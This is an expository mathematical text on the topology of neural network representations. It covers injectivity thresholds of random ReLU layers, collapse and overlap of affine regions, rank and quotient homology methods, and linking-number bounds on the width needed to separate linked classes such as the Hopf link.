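About half as many neurons suffice if we ignore a set of inputs with probability zero. Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2018), in *A probabilistic Takens theorem*, prove that almost every linear map is injective on the remaining inputs if the number of neurons exceeds the dimension of M. However, the ignored inputs can still change the topology. Projecting the tangled wire onto a plane is injective except at a few crossings, but k simple crossings give the shadow k + 1 loops, while the wire has one.

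### The flat torus in three neurons

The flat torus has m = 2, so the theorem gives a width of five neurons. Four are enough here, because the inputs (cos θ1, sin θ1, cos θ2, sin θ2) have only four coordinates and an invertible 4 × 4 matrix keeps every pair of points distinct. A torus also fits into three dimensions, as the surface of a doughnut. Could a single layer of three tanh neurons preserve the flat torus's topology?

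It cannot, because every direction in four dimensions is the direction of a chord of the flat torus. We can shrink any non-zero vector v = (a, b, c, e) until (a, b) and (c, e) both have length at most 2. A unit circle has chords of every length up to 2 in every direction, so some two points on the first circle differ by (a, b). If (a, b) is zero, we use the same point twice. We choose two points on the second circle that differ by (c, e) in the same way. Together these give two different points of the torus whose difference is the shrunken vector.

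A 3 × 4 matrix always sends some non-zero v to zero, so even at full rank it maps two different points of the torus to the same point. Adding a bias and applying tanh can't separate them again, because both operations give equal outputs for equal inputs.

How much of the torus gets glued together depends on the matrix. Dropping the fourth coordinate, sin θ2, glues θ2 to −θ2 for every θ1, which flattens the torus into a cylinder and changes the Betti numbers from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 0). A typical matrix glues points together only along curves where the surface passes through itself.

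A deeper network can get around the problem. One formula for the doughnut is

((2 + cos θ2) cos θ1, (2 + cos θ2) sin θ1, sin θ2).

The formula for a doughnut in three dimensions contains the products cos θ1 cos θ2 and cos θ2 sin θ1, which are not affine functions of the four inputs. A wide layer can approximate these products closely, and a later layer of three neurons can then represent the torus as a doughnut. But training may not find this solution. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* reports that autoencoders with four inputs and a narrowest layer of three neurons could form the doughnut but more often pinched the torus.

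The chord argument works for any number of angles. If the inputs are k angles, each encoded by its cosine and sine, a single tanh layer needs 2k neurons to map different inputs to different outputs, even though the k-dimensional torus formed by the inputs fits into k + 1 dimensions. For ten angles, that means 20 neurons instead of 11.

| Input manifold | m | Fewest neurons for any continuous injective map | Enough for almost every linear map |
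|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Torus | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Klein bottle | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Torus of k angles | k | k + 1 | 2k + 1 |

The last column applies however many coordinates the inputs have. If they have fewer than 2m + 1 coordinates, one neuron per coordinate is enough. These widths are only enough to keep inputs distinct, and a classifier may need a wider layer to separate linked classes.

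### Random ReLU layers

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so an injective matrix does not guarantee an injective layer. In a layer ReLU(Wx) without biases, with d inputs and n neurons, a neuron is active at x if its output there is positive. While the set of active neurons stays the same, the layer is linear and only the active neurons affect its output. If fewer than d are active, x can move in some direction without changing their outputs, and the points along it share an activation vector as long as no other neuron becomes active.

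*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) turned this observation into an exact test for injectivity on the whole input space. A layer is injective exactly when, for every x, the weight vectors that have a non-negative inner product with x span the input space. The layer therefore needs at least 2d neurons, because x and −x each need d active neurons and no neuron can be active at both. With well-chosen weights, 2d neurons are enough. For example, if the layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), subtracting the second from the first recovers x.

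A layer with random weights generally needs more than 2d neurons to be injective. At a fixed input, each neuron is active with probability 1/2, so a layer of 2d neurons has about d active ones. But global injectivity depends on the worst input, which can have far fewer. For independent Gaussian weights, Puthawala and colleagues proved that as d grows, the probability of injectivity tends to 0 if there are at most 3.3 neurons per input dimension, and to 1 if there are at least 10.5. Later work lowered the upper figure to 9.091 and led to a conjecture that the threshold is about 8.34. In *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues refuted that conjecture by relating the problem to the spherical perceptron, a model from the physics of disordered materials. They predicted a threshold near 6.7.

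In October 2026, Xie proved in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* that a sharp threshold exists and that the formula behind this prediction is correct. The probability of injectivity tends to 0 below the threshold and to 1 above it. Xie also proved that the threshold is at least 4 and below 7 neurons per input, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698.

The lower bound arises because nearly 2d random neurons are usually all inactive in some direction. If the layer has 4d neurons, that direction is independent of the roughly 2d others. About half of those are active there, which gives a total of about d active neurons, only just enough.

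Maillard and colleagues point out that leaky ReLU has no such threshold because it is one-to-one. Puthawala and colleagues note that recovering the input may be unstable if the slope for negative numbers is close to zero.

These thresholds are for the whole input space, and a layer may need far fewer neurons for M alone. Large biases can keep every neuron active on M, as with the unit circle shifted by (2, 2). They do so if M lies within distance r of the origin and each neuron's bias is greater than r times the length of its weight vector. Then 2m + 1 random neurons are enough. For a circle in a space of 1,000 dimensions, 3 neurons are enough instead of about 6,700.

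Smaller biases can work too. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) analyses injectivity on a ball of inputs, where raising the biases keeps more neurons active. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) explicitly constructs the largest domain on which a layer with given weights and biases is injective, so a particular layer can be checked for injectivity on its inputs.

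### How ReLU neurons treat a circle

Suppose the inputs form the unit circle around the origin in the plane, and the layer has n neurons with Gaussian weights and zero biases. Each neuron is active on the half of the circle centred on its weight vector and outputs 0 on the other half. The layer sends an arc to the origin exactly when all n weight vectors point into one half of the plane, because then no neuron is active in the opposite direction.

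To find the probability of this, go around the circle anticlockwise. If all n weight directions fit into a half-circle, exactly one of them comes first, with the other n − 1 in the 180 degrees after it. For a given neuron to be first, each of the others has to fall into that half, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n neurons could be first, and no two can be first at once, so the probability of a dead arc is

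n/2ⁿ⁻¹.

This is 75% for n = 3 and about 2% for n = 10.

A dead arc breaks injectivity but need not remove the loop. Suppose three weight vectors point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. No neuron is active between 210 and 270 degrees, so the layer sends a sixth of the circle to the origin. As the angle increases from 270 degrees, the activation vector leaves the origin along the first neuron's axis, passes through a region where all three neurons are active, and returns along the third neuron's axis. It visits no point other than the origin twice. Shrinking an arc of a circle to a point leaves a circle, so the hidden representation has the same topology as the inputs, even though later layers receive the same activations for 220 degrees as for 260.

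The loop survives with probability 1 for any n ≥ 2. Different arcs of the circle have different sets of active neurons, so the layer can only glue points within the same arc. Where two or more neurons are active, their outputs determine the angle, so no points are glued. At least one such arc exists unless the weight vectors are exactly parallel or opposite, which has probability 0. The image of this arc is a curve that meets the rest of the representation only at its ends. The rest is connected, so the two together contain a loop.

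Gluing can also happen on an arc where only one neuron is active. If that neuron's weight direction lies inside the arc, its activation rises to a peak and then falls, so pairs of angles on either side of the peak share an activation vector. The hidden representation then has a spike attached to its loop. Its Betti numbers are still (1, 1, 0), but three strands meet at the base of the spike, so it is not homeomorphic to a circle.

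With three neurons and no biases, there is always either a dead arc or a spike, so the layer is never injective on the circle. Both quickly become rare as neurons are added. A given neuron is the only active one at its own peak with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the chance of any spike is at most n/2ⁿ⁻¹. Adding the chance of a dead arc shows that a layer of ten neurons is injective on the circle with probability at least 96%.

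The calculation is the same for a circle around the origin in any plane of a 1,000-dimensional input space, because only the part of each weight vector that lies in that plane affects the activations. Ten random neurons usually keep such a circle intact, but about 6,700 are needed to keep all possible inputs distinct.

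## How ReLU layers collapse and glue their inputs

A random ReLU layer with zero biases and at least two neurons will, with probability 1, preserve the loop of a circle around the origin. Biases and further layers can remove this loop or create loops that the inputs didn't have. To see how, we have to look at the pieces of input space where the network is affine.

### One affine map for each region

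A deep ReLU network, like a single layer, is affine as long as the set of active neurons stays the same. All inputs with the same pattern of active neurons, counting every layer so far, form a region. If Q_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron in layer k and a 0 for each inactive one, the linear part of the map to layer l is

Q_l W_l ⋯ Q_1 W_1.

Its rank cannot exceed the number of active neurons in any of these layers.

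Each region is a convex polyhedron because finitely many linear inequalities define it. A layer of n neurons divides a d-dimensional space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, a classical result given in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014). Ten neurons, for example, divide a plane into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions.

A first-layer neuron switches on or off across a hyperplane, which is a straight line when the input is two-dimensional. The boundary of a deeper neuron bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) draw a small example in which three first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions. The boundary of one second-layer neuron is a closed ring of six segments that splits six of those regions in two, making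 13 in total. They prove that, outside a set of weights of measure zero, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the input dimension, however wide or deep the network is. For 784-pixel images, that still allows an average of 1,568 neighbours per region, and listing all the regions is intractable for most networks.

The activation pattern has to include all the layers. Beshkov gives the example of a function on [−1, 1] that rises as x + 1 up to x = 0 and then falls as 1 − x. A ReLU network can compute it with a single output neuron that is active throughout, but the function has two affine pieces with the same image.

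Since each region has one affine map, two inputs can share an activation vector in only two ways:

- **Collapse.** Both inputs lie in the same region, and the affine map flattens that region into fewer dimensions. It merges two points exactly when its linear part sends their difference to zero.
- **Overlap.** The inputs lie in different regions, and the images of those regions meet.

Beshkov calls these the rank source and the overlap source. A single ReLU layer can collapse inputs within a region but cannot make two regions overlap in its output, because the regions, like the arcs of the circle earlier, differ in which neurons are active. Overlap requires another affine map after the ReLU.

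### Collapse on a circle

A ReLU layer with two neurons, an identity weight matrix and zero biases sends the point at angle θ on the unit circle to (ReLU(cos θ), ReLU(sin θ)). Its four regions are the quadrants of the plane.

| Angles | Active neurons | Image | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 90° | both | the same quarter arc | 2 |
| 90° to 180° | second only | (0, sin θ), from (0, 1) down to the origin | 1 |
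| 180° to 270° | none | the origin | 0 |
| 270° to 360° | first only | (cos θ, 0), from the origin out to (1, 0) | 1 |

As θ goes once around the input circle, the activation vector traces the outline of a quarter disc, staying at the origin for a quarter of the turn. The outline is a loop, so the hidden representation is still homeomorphic to the input circle, even though the layer collapses an arc of inputs to a single point.

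The layer flattens the whole quadrant between 90 and 180 degrees onto a line, so points in the quadrant merge when they have the same height. Because the arc of M in that quadrant has only one point at each height, none of its points merge. Low rank therefore makes gluing on M possible but not inevitable.

Now keep the weights and set both biases to −0.8, so that the layer computes

(ReLU(cos θ − 0.8), ReLU(sin θ − 0.8)).

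The first neuron is active only within 36.9 degrees of θ = 0, and the second only within 36.9 degrees of θ = 90. They are never active together, because a point of the circle cannot have both coordinates above 0.8. As θ goes from −36.9 to 36.9 degrees, the activation vector moves 0.2 out along the first axis and back to the origin. It does the same on the second axis around θ = 90. The remaining 212.5 degrees of the circle map to the origin. The image is two segments of length 0.2 that meet at a right angle. This is topologically an interval, with Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), so the layer has removed the circle's loop.

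In this example, the layer glues points within regions in two ways. The region with no active neuron contains two separate arcs, from 36.9 to 53.1 degrees and from 126.9 to 323.1, and the layer sends both to the origin. The region where only the first neuron is active contains a single arc, which folds in half, so 25.8 and −25.8 degrees both map to (0.1, 0). The rank is 1 there, as it was on the arc between 90 and 180 degrees, which did not fold. This arc folds because it has vertical chords and the map flattens the vertical direction. If the flattened direction were random, an arc of α degrees (up to 180) would have a chord along it with probability α/180, which is 41% for this arc and about 0.6% for an arc of one degree.

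Only a fairly large negative bias destroys the loop. If both biases equal −c, with c positive, both neurons are active at some angles as long as c is below 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The image then contains a loop, with a spike on each axis. Above 0.707, only the two segments remain.

### A loop made by overlap

The network that traced a triangle in the discussion of compactness is an example of overlap without collapse, once we include the endpoint t = 3. The corners of its ReLUs at 1 and 2 divide the interval [0, 3] into three regions:

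- For t from 0 to 1, (x, y) = (t, 0).
- For t from 1 to 2, (x, y) = (2 − t, t − 1).
- For t from 2 to 3, (x, y) = (0, 3 − t).

Each formula is one-to-one, so no region collapses. The sides of the triangle meet at (1, 0) and (0, 1) only because neighbouring regions share the inputs t = 1 and t = 2. But t = 0 and t = 3 are different inputs that both map to (0, 0). This one overlap joins the ends of the interval and changes its Betti numbers from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0).

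The three ReLU neurons keep all inputs distinct, since the first of them outputs t. The gluing happens when the next affine map reduces three numbers to two, and it is sensitive to the exact weights. The second coordinate is y = ReLU(t − 1) − 2 ReLU(t − 2). If we change the last coefficient from −2 to −1.9, the path stops at (0, 0.1), and its exact topology is again that of an interval. If we change it to −2.1, the path returns to (0, 0) and overshoots, which leaves a loop with a short tail.

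Overlap can also destroy loops. Montúfar and colleagues say that a map identifies two parts of its input space if it sends them to the same image, and they compare this to folding paper. Their first example is (x, y) ↦ (|x|, |y|), which four ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This map folds the plane along both axes, so the unit circle becomes a quarter arc, which has no loop, even though the map has full rank on every quadrant.

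Depth multiplies such folds. The alternating sum ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 1) + 2 ReLU(t − 2) − …, with p terms, folds the interval [0, p] onto [0, 1], so that p unit segments lie on top of one another. If a network does this to each of its d input coordinates, it stacks pᵈ unit cubes into one, and the next hidden layer can fold the result again. With two inputs and eight neurons per layer, p is 4 and each layer contributes a factor of 16, so three layers stack 4,096 squares into one. Whatever later layers compute on that square applies to all 4,096. Montúfar and colleagues chose these weights by hand, but the overlap survives small changes to them. The squares overlap in whole areas, which a small change shrinks but does not remove, whereas the triangle depended on two endpoints touching.

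Most networks will mix the two mechanisms. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) describes a ReLU network on the plane whose single output peaks at (−2, −2) and (2, 2) and is 0 away from them. (As printed, the formula subtracts 2 before its last ReLUs and is 0 everywhere; subtracting 1 produces the peaks.) The inputs with output 0.5 form two separate diamond-shaped loops. Overlap glues these loops together, while nearly all of the plane collapses to 0. The paper adds that strictly increasing activation functions prevent folding. This is true of the activation itself, but the next weight matrix can still fold, as tanh 2x − tanh x showed earlier.

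A network can often choose between the two mechanisms. In the XOR problem the inputs are the four corners of a square, and the network has to give (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same output and separate them from (0, 1) and (1, 0). Beshkov solves it in two ways. In the first, one layer computes ReLU(y − x − 0.5) and ReLU(x − y − 0.5). Both neurons are inactive at (0, 0) and at (1, 1), so the two corners collapse to the origin together. In the second, a layer of four neurons computes

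ReLU(2x + y − 0.5), ReLU(x + 2y − 0.5), ReLU(2.5 − 2x − y), ReLU(2.5 − x − 2y).

The first layer sends (0, 0) to (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5) and (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0). The next layer subtracts the second value from the first and the fourth from the third, so it sends both corners to (0, 0). The corners come from different regions, so this is overlap. Beshkov counts it as pure overlap, which is right for four isolated inputs. If the inputs filled the square, the same network would also collapse some of them, because near (0, 0) its output is (0, ReLU(y − x)), which is (0, 0) over the whole area where y ≤ x.

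Counting changes in the activation pattern is a less computationally demanding way to look for folds. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, follow straight paths through input space and record the Hamming distance between activation patterns (the number of neurons whose on/off state differs). The patterns along a straight path usually bend back toward the starting pattern, and their measure quantifies how far. But a path can return to the same activation vector without returning to the same pattern. In the triangle, the activation vector returns to its starting value while the pattern moves steadily away from where it started.

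### Finding holes from low-rank regions

In *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, Beshkov and Einevoll (2024) use collapse to work out how the topology changes. They compute the rank of the affine map on each region, mark the regions where the rank is too low for the map to be one-to-one, and ask what happens to the holes of M if the part of M in those regions shrinks to a point.

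Relative homology answers that question. For a subset A of M, the relative homology group H_k(M, A) describes, for k ≥ 1 and reasonably well-behaved sets, the k-dimensional holes of the space that we get by shrinking A to one point. A chain of maps connects it to the holes of A and M:

H_1(A) → H_1(M) → H_1(M, A) → H_0(A) → H_0(M).

The chain is exact, which means that each map sends to zero precisely what the map before it produces. Suppose M is a circle and A consists of k separate arcs. The arcs have no loops, so the loop of M remains in H_1(M, A). The k arcs all lie in the one connected piece of M, which leaves k − 1 independent differences between arcs. Each adds another loop to H_1(M, A), for a total of k.

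With zero biases, there is one inactive arc, between 180 and 270 degrees, so k = 1 and the circle keeps its one loop. With biases of −0.8, there are two inactive arcs. Shrinking both to the same point gives a figure-eight, and each of its loops is an arc where only one neuron is active. Those arcs lie in regions of rank 1, so the method shrinks them as well, leaving a single point. The point's Betti numbers, (1, 0, 0), match those of the true image.

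The same reasoning works on a torus. If A is a loop that goes around the tube the short way, shrinking A to a point removes that loop but leaves the long loop and the void. The result is a sphere with two of its points joined, and the Betti numbers change from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 1).

Shrinking a region is a substitute for what the network does to it. According to Beshkov, this works for regions of rank zero and one but can fail at higher ranks. For example, suppose the input circle lies in the horizontal plane of a three-dimensional space, and the map drops the vertical coordinate. The map has rank 2 instead of 3 but leaves the circle unchanged, so a method that shrinks every low-rank region would delete a loop that is still there. Low rank means that the topology may change, but one has to check M itself before concluding that it did.

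How common are low-rank regions? Beshkov and Einevoll find them in randomly initialised narrow networks. As width increases, the network becomes more likely to preserve the homology of its inputs. A short calculation shows why. Each Gaussian neuron without a bias is active at a fixed input with probability 1/2, so in a layer with two inputs and four neurons, fewer than two are active, and the rank drops, with probability 5/16, or 31%. With ten neurons it is about 1%. Depth makes it worse, because every layer is another chance to lose rank. By the fifth layer, the probability at a given input is about 85% for width 4 and 5% for width 10. (These figures are for a typical input, not the worst one.)

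Width only helps if the weights are random enough. Beshkov and Einevoll also vary the mean of the weights and construct wide networks that still have low-rank regions. They connect these networks with Dale's principle, a rule of thumb from neuroscience that a neuron's outgoing connections either all excite their targets or all inhibit them. Each column of a weight matrix then has a single sign. If only inhibitory neurons are active in one layer, every neuron in the next layer receives a negative sum, and without positive biases they all output zero, no matter how many there are.

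A modest shift in the mean of the weights has a large effect when a layer has many inputs. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, and its weights have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1. For a unit input vector whose coordinates are all −0.1, each neuron's value before the ReLU has mean −3 and standard deviation 1, so the neuron is active with probability 0.13%. With probability 87%, all the neurons in a layer of 100 are inactive on this input. If the weights had mean zero, that probability would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

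Beshkov and Einevoll also trained simple feedforward networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on small classification and regression problems. They found that a network's effect on the topology of the data depends on whether the task is continuous. The loss function may explain why. A single neuron that computes ReLU(sin θ) can tell the upper half of a circle from the lower half, and it can send the whole lower half to zero without making an error there. But a regression network that has to output (cos θ, sin θ) makes errors on any arc it collapses. If all points on an arc of α degrees (up to 180) have the same activation vector, the network gives the same output for all of them, so its worst error is at least sin(α/2), which is about 0.71 for a quarter of the circle.

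### Quotient homology

Shrinking low-rank regions can't explain the triangle, which has none. Beshkov takes the opposite approach and keeps track of overlaps. The set of all points of M that share one activation vector is a class, and the overlap decomposition O_Φ is the collection of classes that involve two or more regions. Gluing each of these classes to a point, and nothing else, gives the quotient M/O_Φ. The main theorem states that if the part of M inside every region is convex, then

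H_k(Φ(M)) ≅ H_k(M/O_Φ) for every k.

The hidden representation has the same holes as the input manifold after we glue only the overlaps. Collapse does not affect the holes because of the convexity condition. When an affine map acts on a convex piece, the points it sends to any one place form a convex set, which can shrink to a point without opening or closing a hole. For example, flattening a filled square onto one of its edges changes its dimension from 2 to 1 but leaves its Betti numbers at (1, 0, 0).

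The triangle satisfies the condition because its three pieces are intervals. O_Φ contains the single class {0, 3}, so the quotient is an interval with its ends joined, and the theorem correctly gives one loop.

The circle with biases of −0.8 shows why the theorem requires convexity. A convex set contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and an arc doesn't, so the theorem does not apply. If we counted overlaps anyway, we would predict one loop, because a single layer has no overlaps and M/O_Φ is therefore the original circle. The actual image is two segments with no loops.

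| Example | True Betti numbers | Shrinking low-rank regions | Gluing overlaps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, two neurons, biases 0 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Circle, two neurons, biases −0.8 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Interval to triangle | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Circle under (\|x\|, \|y\|) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The correct result in the first row also follows without convexity. Beshkov notes that a weaker condition is enough: each set of points merged by collapse must be contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point within itself. With zero biases, the only merged set is one quarter arc, which is contractible. With biases of −0.8, the merged sets include pairs of separate points, such as those at 25.8 and −25.8 degrees, and a pair of separate arcs, none of which are contractible.

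The same example shows a gap in Beshkov's formal statement that the two sources account for all gluing. The statement defines the rank source as applying where the rank is below m, the dimension of M. On the folded arcs the rank and m are both 1, so the pair at ±25.8 degrees belongs to neither source. Replacing m in the definition with the number of input coordinates, which is 2 here, fixes this.

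Beshkov expects the convexity condition to hold in any large enough network, because more neurons mean smaller regions. As evidence, Beshkov shows that in the last layers of a wide network trained on MNIST, each occupied region contains just one image. But we can't infer the shape of the manifold around an image from that image alone. The condition also can't strictly hold for a circle, because even a very short arc isn't convex. Smaller regions do make the weaker condition likely, because a short arc rarely has a chord in the direction that its region flattens.

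We can also repair the example by cutting the regions further along the two coordinate axes, as two extra neurons would if the network ignored their outputs. The angles 25.8 and −25.8 then lie in different regions, as do the separate inactive arcs, so all the harmful gluing counts as overlap and the quotient has the right Betti numbers. How finely we divide the input space therefore partly determines whether a gluing counts as collapse or overlap, but it doesn't change which points share an activation vector.

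### Computing the overlaps

Beshkov's algorithm works on a finite sample from M and only considers regions that contain at least one sample point. It writes each region as a list of inequalities Ax ≤ b. For a sample point p in region 1, with affine map Φ₁, and for another region 2, with affine map Φ₂, it asks whether any x satisfies

A₂x ≤ b₂ and Φ₂(x) = Φ₁(p).

All these constraints are linear, so a linear-programming solver can decide whether a solution exists. A union-find procedure merges the pairs into classes, so if a overlaps with b and b with c, all three end up together. The algorithm then sets the distances within each class to zero, recomputes all other distances as shortest paths, and applies persistent homology to the inputs. The method needs distances between inputs and a sample dense enough to show the topology of M, but it doesn't need distances in the hidden layer.

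Beshkov tested the method on networks trained to draw curves. Each had three layers of 50 neurons and received 500 evenly spaced numbers between −π and π. In one case, the ends of the curve came close without meeting. Persistent homology on the output detected a loop, much as it would for the triangle with a gap of 0.1, while quotient homology correctly detected none. In another case, both methods detected two loops, and the list of overlaps also showed which inputs the network had mapped to the same output to form them. In trained classifiers, the method showed that holes disappear more gradually from layer to layer than persistent homology had suggested.

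The equality Φ₂(x) = Φ₁(p) is exact, but the algorithm searches for x in all of region 2, not only in M. This can produce false gluings, which Beshkov compares to type 1 errors in statistics. For instance, let M consist of one short horizontal segment near (1, 0) and another near (−1, 1), and let the network compute (|x|, y). The images of the segments are a distance of 1 apart, so the hidden representation has two pieces. But the left half-plane contains (−1, 0), which has the same output as (1, 0), and the right half-plane contains (1, 1), which has the same output as (−1, 1). The algorithm therefore flags both segments. It merges all points that lie in the same intersection of images, so it glues the segments together and reports one piece instead of two.

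The method can also make the opposite error and miss a gluing, because it leaves out any region without a sample point, even if M passes through it. Beshkov says this problem appears very severe, since a practical network has far more of these empty regions than occupied ones. Including empty regions would find more of the missing overlaps, but it would also produce more false ones where those regions do not meet M. Beshkov shows ten further curves, of which one has a clear missed gluing and another arguably has one.

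The triangle is hard for the algorithm for a different reason. Its only overlap is between t = 0 and t = 3, so the solver finds it only if the sample contains one of these exact values. Beshkov's curve experiments avoid this difficulty, perhaps by accident, because they feed each number θ to the network as the point (θ, 0). The extra coordinate gives every region an area. Where the curve crosses itself, the images of two regions then usually overlap in an area too, so nearby sample points can reveal the crossing. The solver matches these points with partners off the line of real inputs, and such partners cause false gluings elsewhere.

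To save time, Beshkov skips pairs of regions at least a distance δ apart, with δ = 1 in most experiments. This shortcut can miss overlaps between distant inputs. In the triangle, the regions [0, 1] and [2, 3] are exactly 1 apart, so by the paper's formula the search would skip the one pair that matters.

Without such shortcuts, the amount of computation grows quickly. For a network with d inputs and L layers of width w, the number of regions grows like w^(Ld) in the worst case, but typically only like the number of neurons to the power d. Ignoring constants, two inputs and four layers of 25 neurons give about 150 billion regions in the worst case and 10,000 in the typical one. Restricting the search to occupied regions caps their number at the sample size S, so the number of linear programmes is at most of order S², or up to about a million for a thousand samples. Each programme takes polynomial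 time, but its size grows with the number of inputs and neurons. Beshkov concludes that the method can still require a prohibitive amount of computation for modern networks, and suggests describing the regions more compactly to reduce it.

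## Linked classes and the architectures that can separate them

So far we have treated the inputs as one set and asked which of its points a layer glues together. A classifier's inputs form at least two sets, one for each class, and the relative position of these sets also matters. Suppose one class is a disc and the other a ring. The Betti numbers are (1, 0, 0) for the disc and (1, 1, 0) for the ring, whether the disc lies inside the ring or next to it. But a straight line can separate them only if the disc lies next to the ring.

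### A disc inside a ring

In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah considers a disc of points within 1/3 of the origin (class A) and a ring of points between 2/3 and 1 away from it (class B). Olah claims that a network of sigmoid-type units can't classify both correctly unless some layer has at least three units, however many layers it has.

The last step of a classifier draws a line through the final hidden layer (a plane if the layer has three units), so the two classes must end up on opposite sides of it. In a network with two units per layer, if every weight matrix is invertible, every layer is a homeomorphism, as we saw earlier, so the image of the ring still surrounds the image of the disc and no line separates them. If some matrix is not invertible, it collapses each line in some direction to a point. A line in that direction through a point of the disc also hits the ring,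 so the layer sends a point of each class to the same place.

This proof doesn't cover ReLU, which is not one-to-one. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that, even with ReLU, if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a decision region (the set of inputs that the network assigns to one class) is unbounded. The piece that contains the disc would therefore have to extend to infinity, which it can't do without crossing the ring.

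A third unit makes the problem easy. Suppose three tanh units have weight vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, and each unit has a bias of 0.66. The sum of their outputs is above 1.66 on the whole disc and below 1.52 on the whole ring, so a plane separates the classes. The layer bends the input plane into a shallow dome with the disc at the top. It preserves the topology of both the disc and the ring because it is a full-rank tanh layer.

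### The linking number

In three dimensions, the corresponding problem is the Hopf link, the pair of interlocked rings introduced earlier. To define its linking number, choose a direction of travel along each ring. For a point x on the first ring X and a point y on the second ring Y, the vector (x − y)/|x − y| has length 1, so it is a point on the unit sphere. As x and y run over their rings, this point moves over the sphere, and the linking number is the net number of times it covers the sphere. Gauss's integral computes it:

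link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮_X ∮_Y (x − y) · (dx × dy) / |x − y|³.

The linking number is easier to find by hand from a drawing of the two rings. Each place where one ring crosses the other counts as +1 if the upper strand would have to turn anticlockwise to line up with the lower one, and −1 if clockwise. The linking number is half the total. If one ring lies on top of the other on a table, the two crossings have opposite signs and the linking number is 0. In the Hopf link, the first ring passes over the second at one crossing and under it at the other, so both crossings have the same sign and the linking number is 1 or −1, depending on the directions of travel.

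The linking number varies continuously as the rings move, as long as they don't touch each other. Since it is always an integer, it must stay constant, even if a ring passes through itself.

A linear readout can therefore separate the two rings only if their linking number is 0. Suppose a plane separates them in the last hidden layer. We can shrink each ring to a point on its own side without the rings ever meeting. The vector between two single points is constant and covers none of the sphere, so their linking number is 0. Because the rings never met, it must also have been 0 before we shrank them.

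### Why three neurons per layer are not enough

Ren and Lim prove that no ReLU network with three neurons per layer can separate the Hopf link perfectly, however deep it is. Suppose one did. The images of the two rings could not share a point in any layer, because later layers would give that point a single output. The linking number would therefore be defined at every layer, starting at 1 or −1 and ending at 0, so some step would have to change it. There are three kinds of step to check.

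**Invertible affine maps.** These are homeomorphisms of the whole space, so they preserve the linking number, except that a mirror reflection reverses its sign.

**Activations.** Let σ be the activation applied to each coordinate, and move every point x of both rings along a straight line to its new position:

H_t(x) = (1 − t)x + tσ(x), with t running from 0 to 1.

Take x on one ring and y on the other. They differ in some coordinate i, say x_i < y_i. ReLU never decreases, so σ(x_i) ≤ σ(y_i), and therefore

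(1 − t)x_i + tσ(x_i) < (1 − t)y_i + tσ(y_i) for every t below 1.

The two points can't collide before t = 1, and they don't collide at t = 1 because we have assumed that the images are disjoint. The rings therefore never touch, so the linking number stays the same.

**An affine map f without full rank** flattens some direction v, so sliding a ring along v doesn't change the ring's image under f. If the images of the two rings were disjoint, we could slide the second ring along v without ever hitting the first, because two points that met would have the same image. Once the second ring was far enough away, a plane would separate the rings and their linking number would be 0. But sliding without contact can't change the linking number from 1 or −1, so the images must meet.

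None of these steps can change the linking number to 0 while keeping the classes apart. Adding layers doesn't help, because the argument applies to each layer.

The proof requires only that the activation be continuous and monotonic, so it also covers tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. It works in higher dimensions too, for closed manifolds of dimensions m and n in a space of dimension d = m + n + 1, such as two linked spheres in five dimensions. The case m = 0, n = 1 and d = 2 is a point inside a circle, so the proof extends Olah's claim to ReLU.

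Yang (2025), in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks*, had reached a similar result by a different deformation. Yang lets each coordinate follow dx/dt = ReLU(x) − x, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and moves negative ones towards 0. A corollary is that if a network has a single output and no layer wider than its input, its output at the centre of a sphere must equal its output somewhere on the sphere. If the correct values are 0 at the centre and 1 on the sphere, the network is wrong by at least 0.5 at one of those two points.

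### Folding the rings apart

The proof fails if the activation can reverse the order of two numbers, as GELU does to the left of its minimum, where it decreases. If each number moves in a straight line from its old position to its new one, two numbers whose order is reversed must pass each other. Two rings may pass through each other in the same way.

The simplest function with this property is the absolute value, which folds the line at 0. Ren and Lim use it to separate the Hopf link, placed so that X is (cos t, sin t, 0) and Y is (0, 1 + cos s, sin s):

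1. Take the absolute value of the second coordinate. X folds into a half circle, which it traces there and back, and Y does not change. The linking number is now 0, because the half circle can shrink along itself to a point without touching Y.
2. Replace the second coordinate y by 1 − y, then take the absolute value of all three coordinates. X becomes (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and Y becomes (0, |cos s|, |sin s|).
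3. The quantity y + z − x is now at most 0 on X and at least 1 on Y, so the plane where it equals 1/2 separates them.

This network separates the classes perfectly, but it turns both rings into arcs, so the Betti numbers of the pair fall from (2, 2, 0) to (2, 0, 0).

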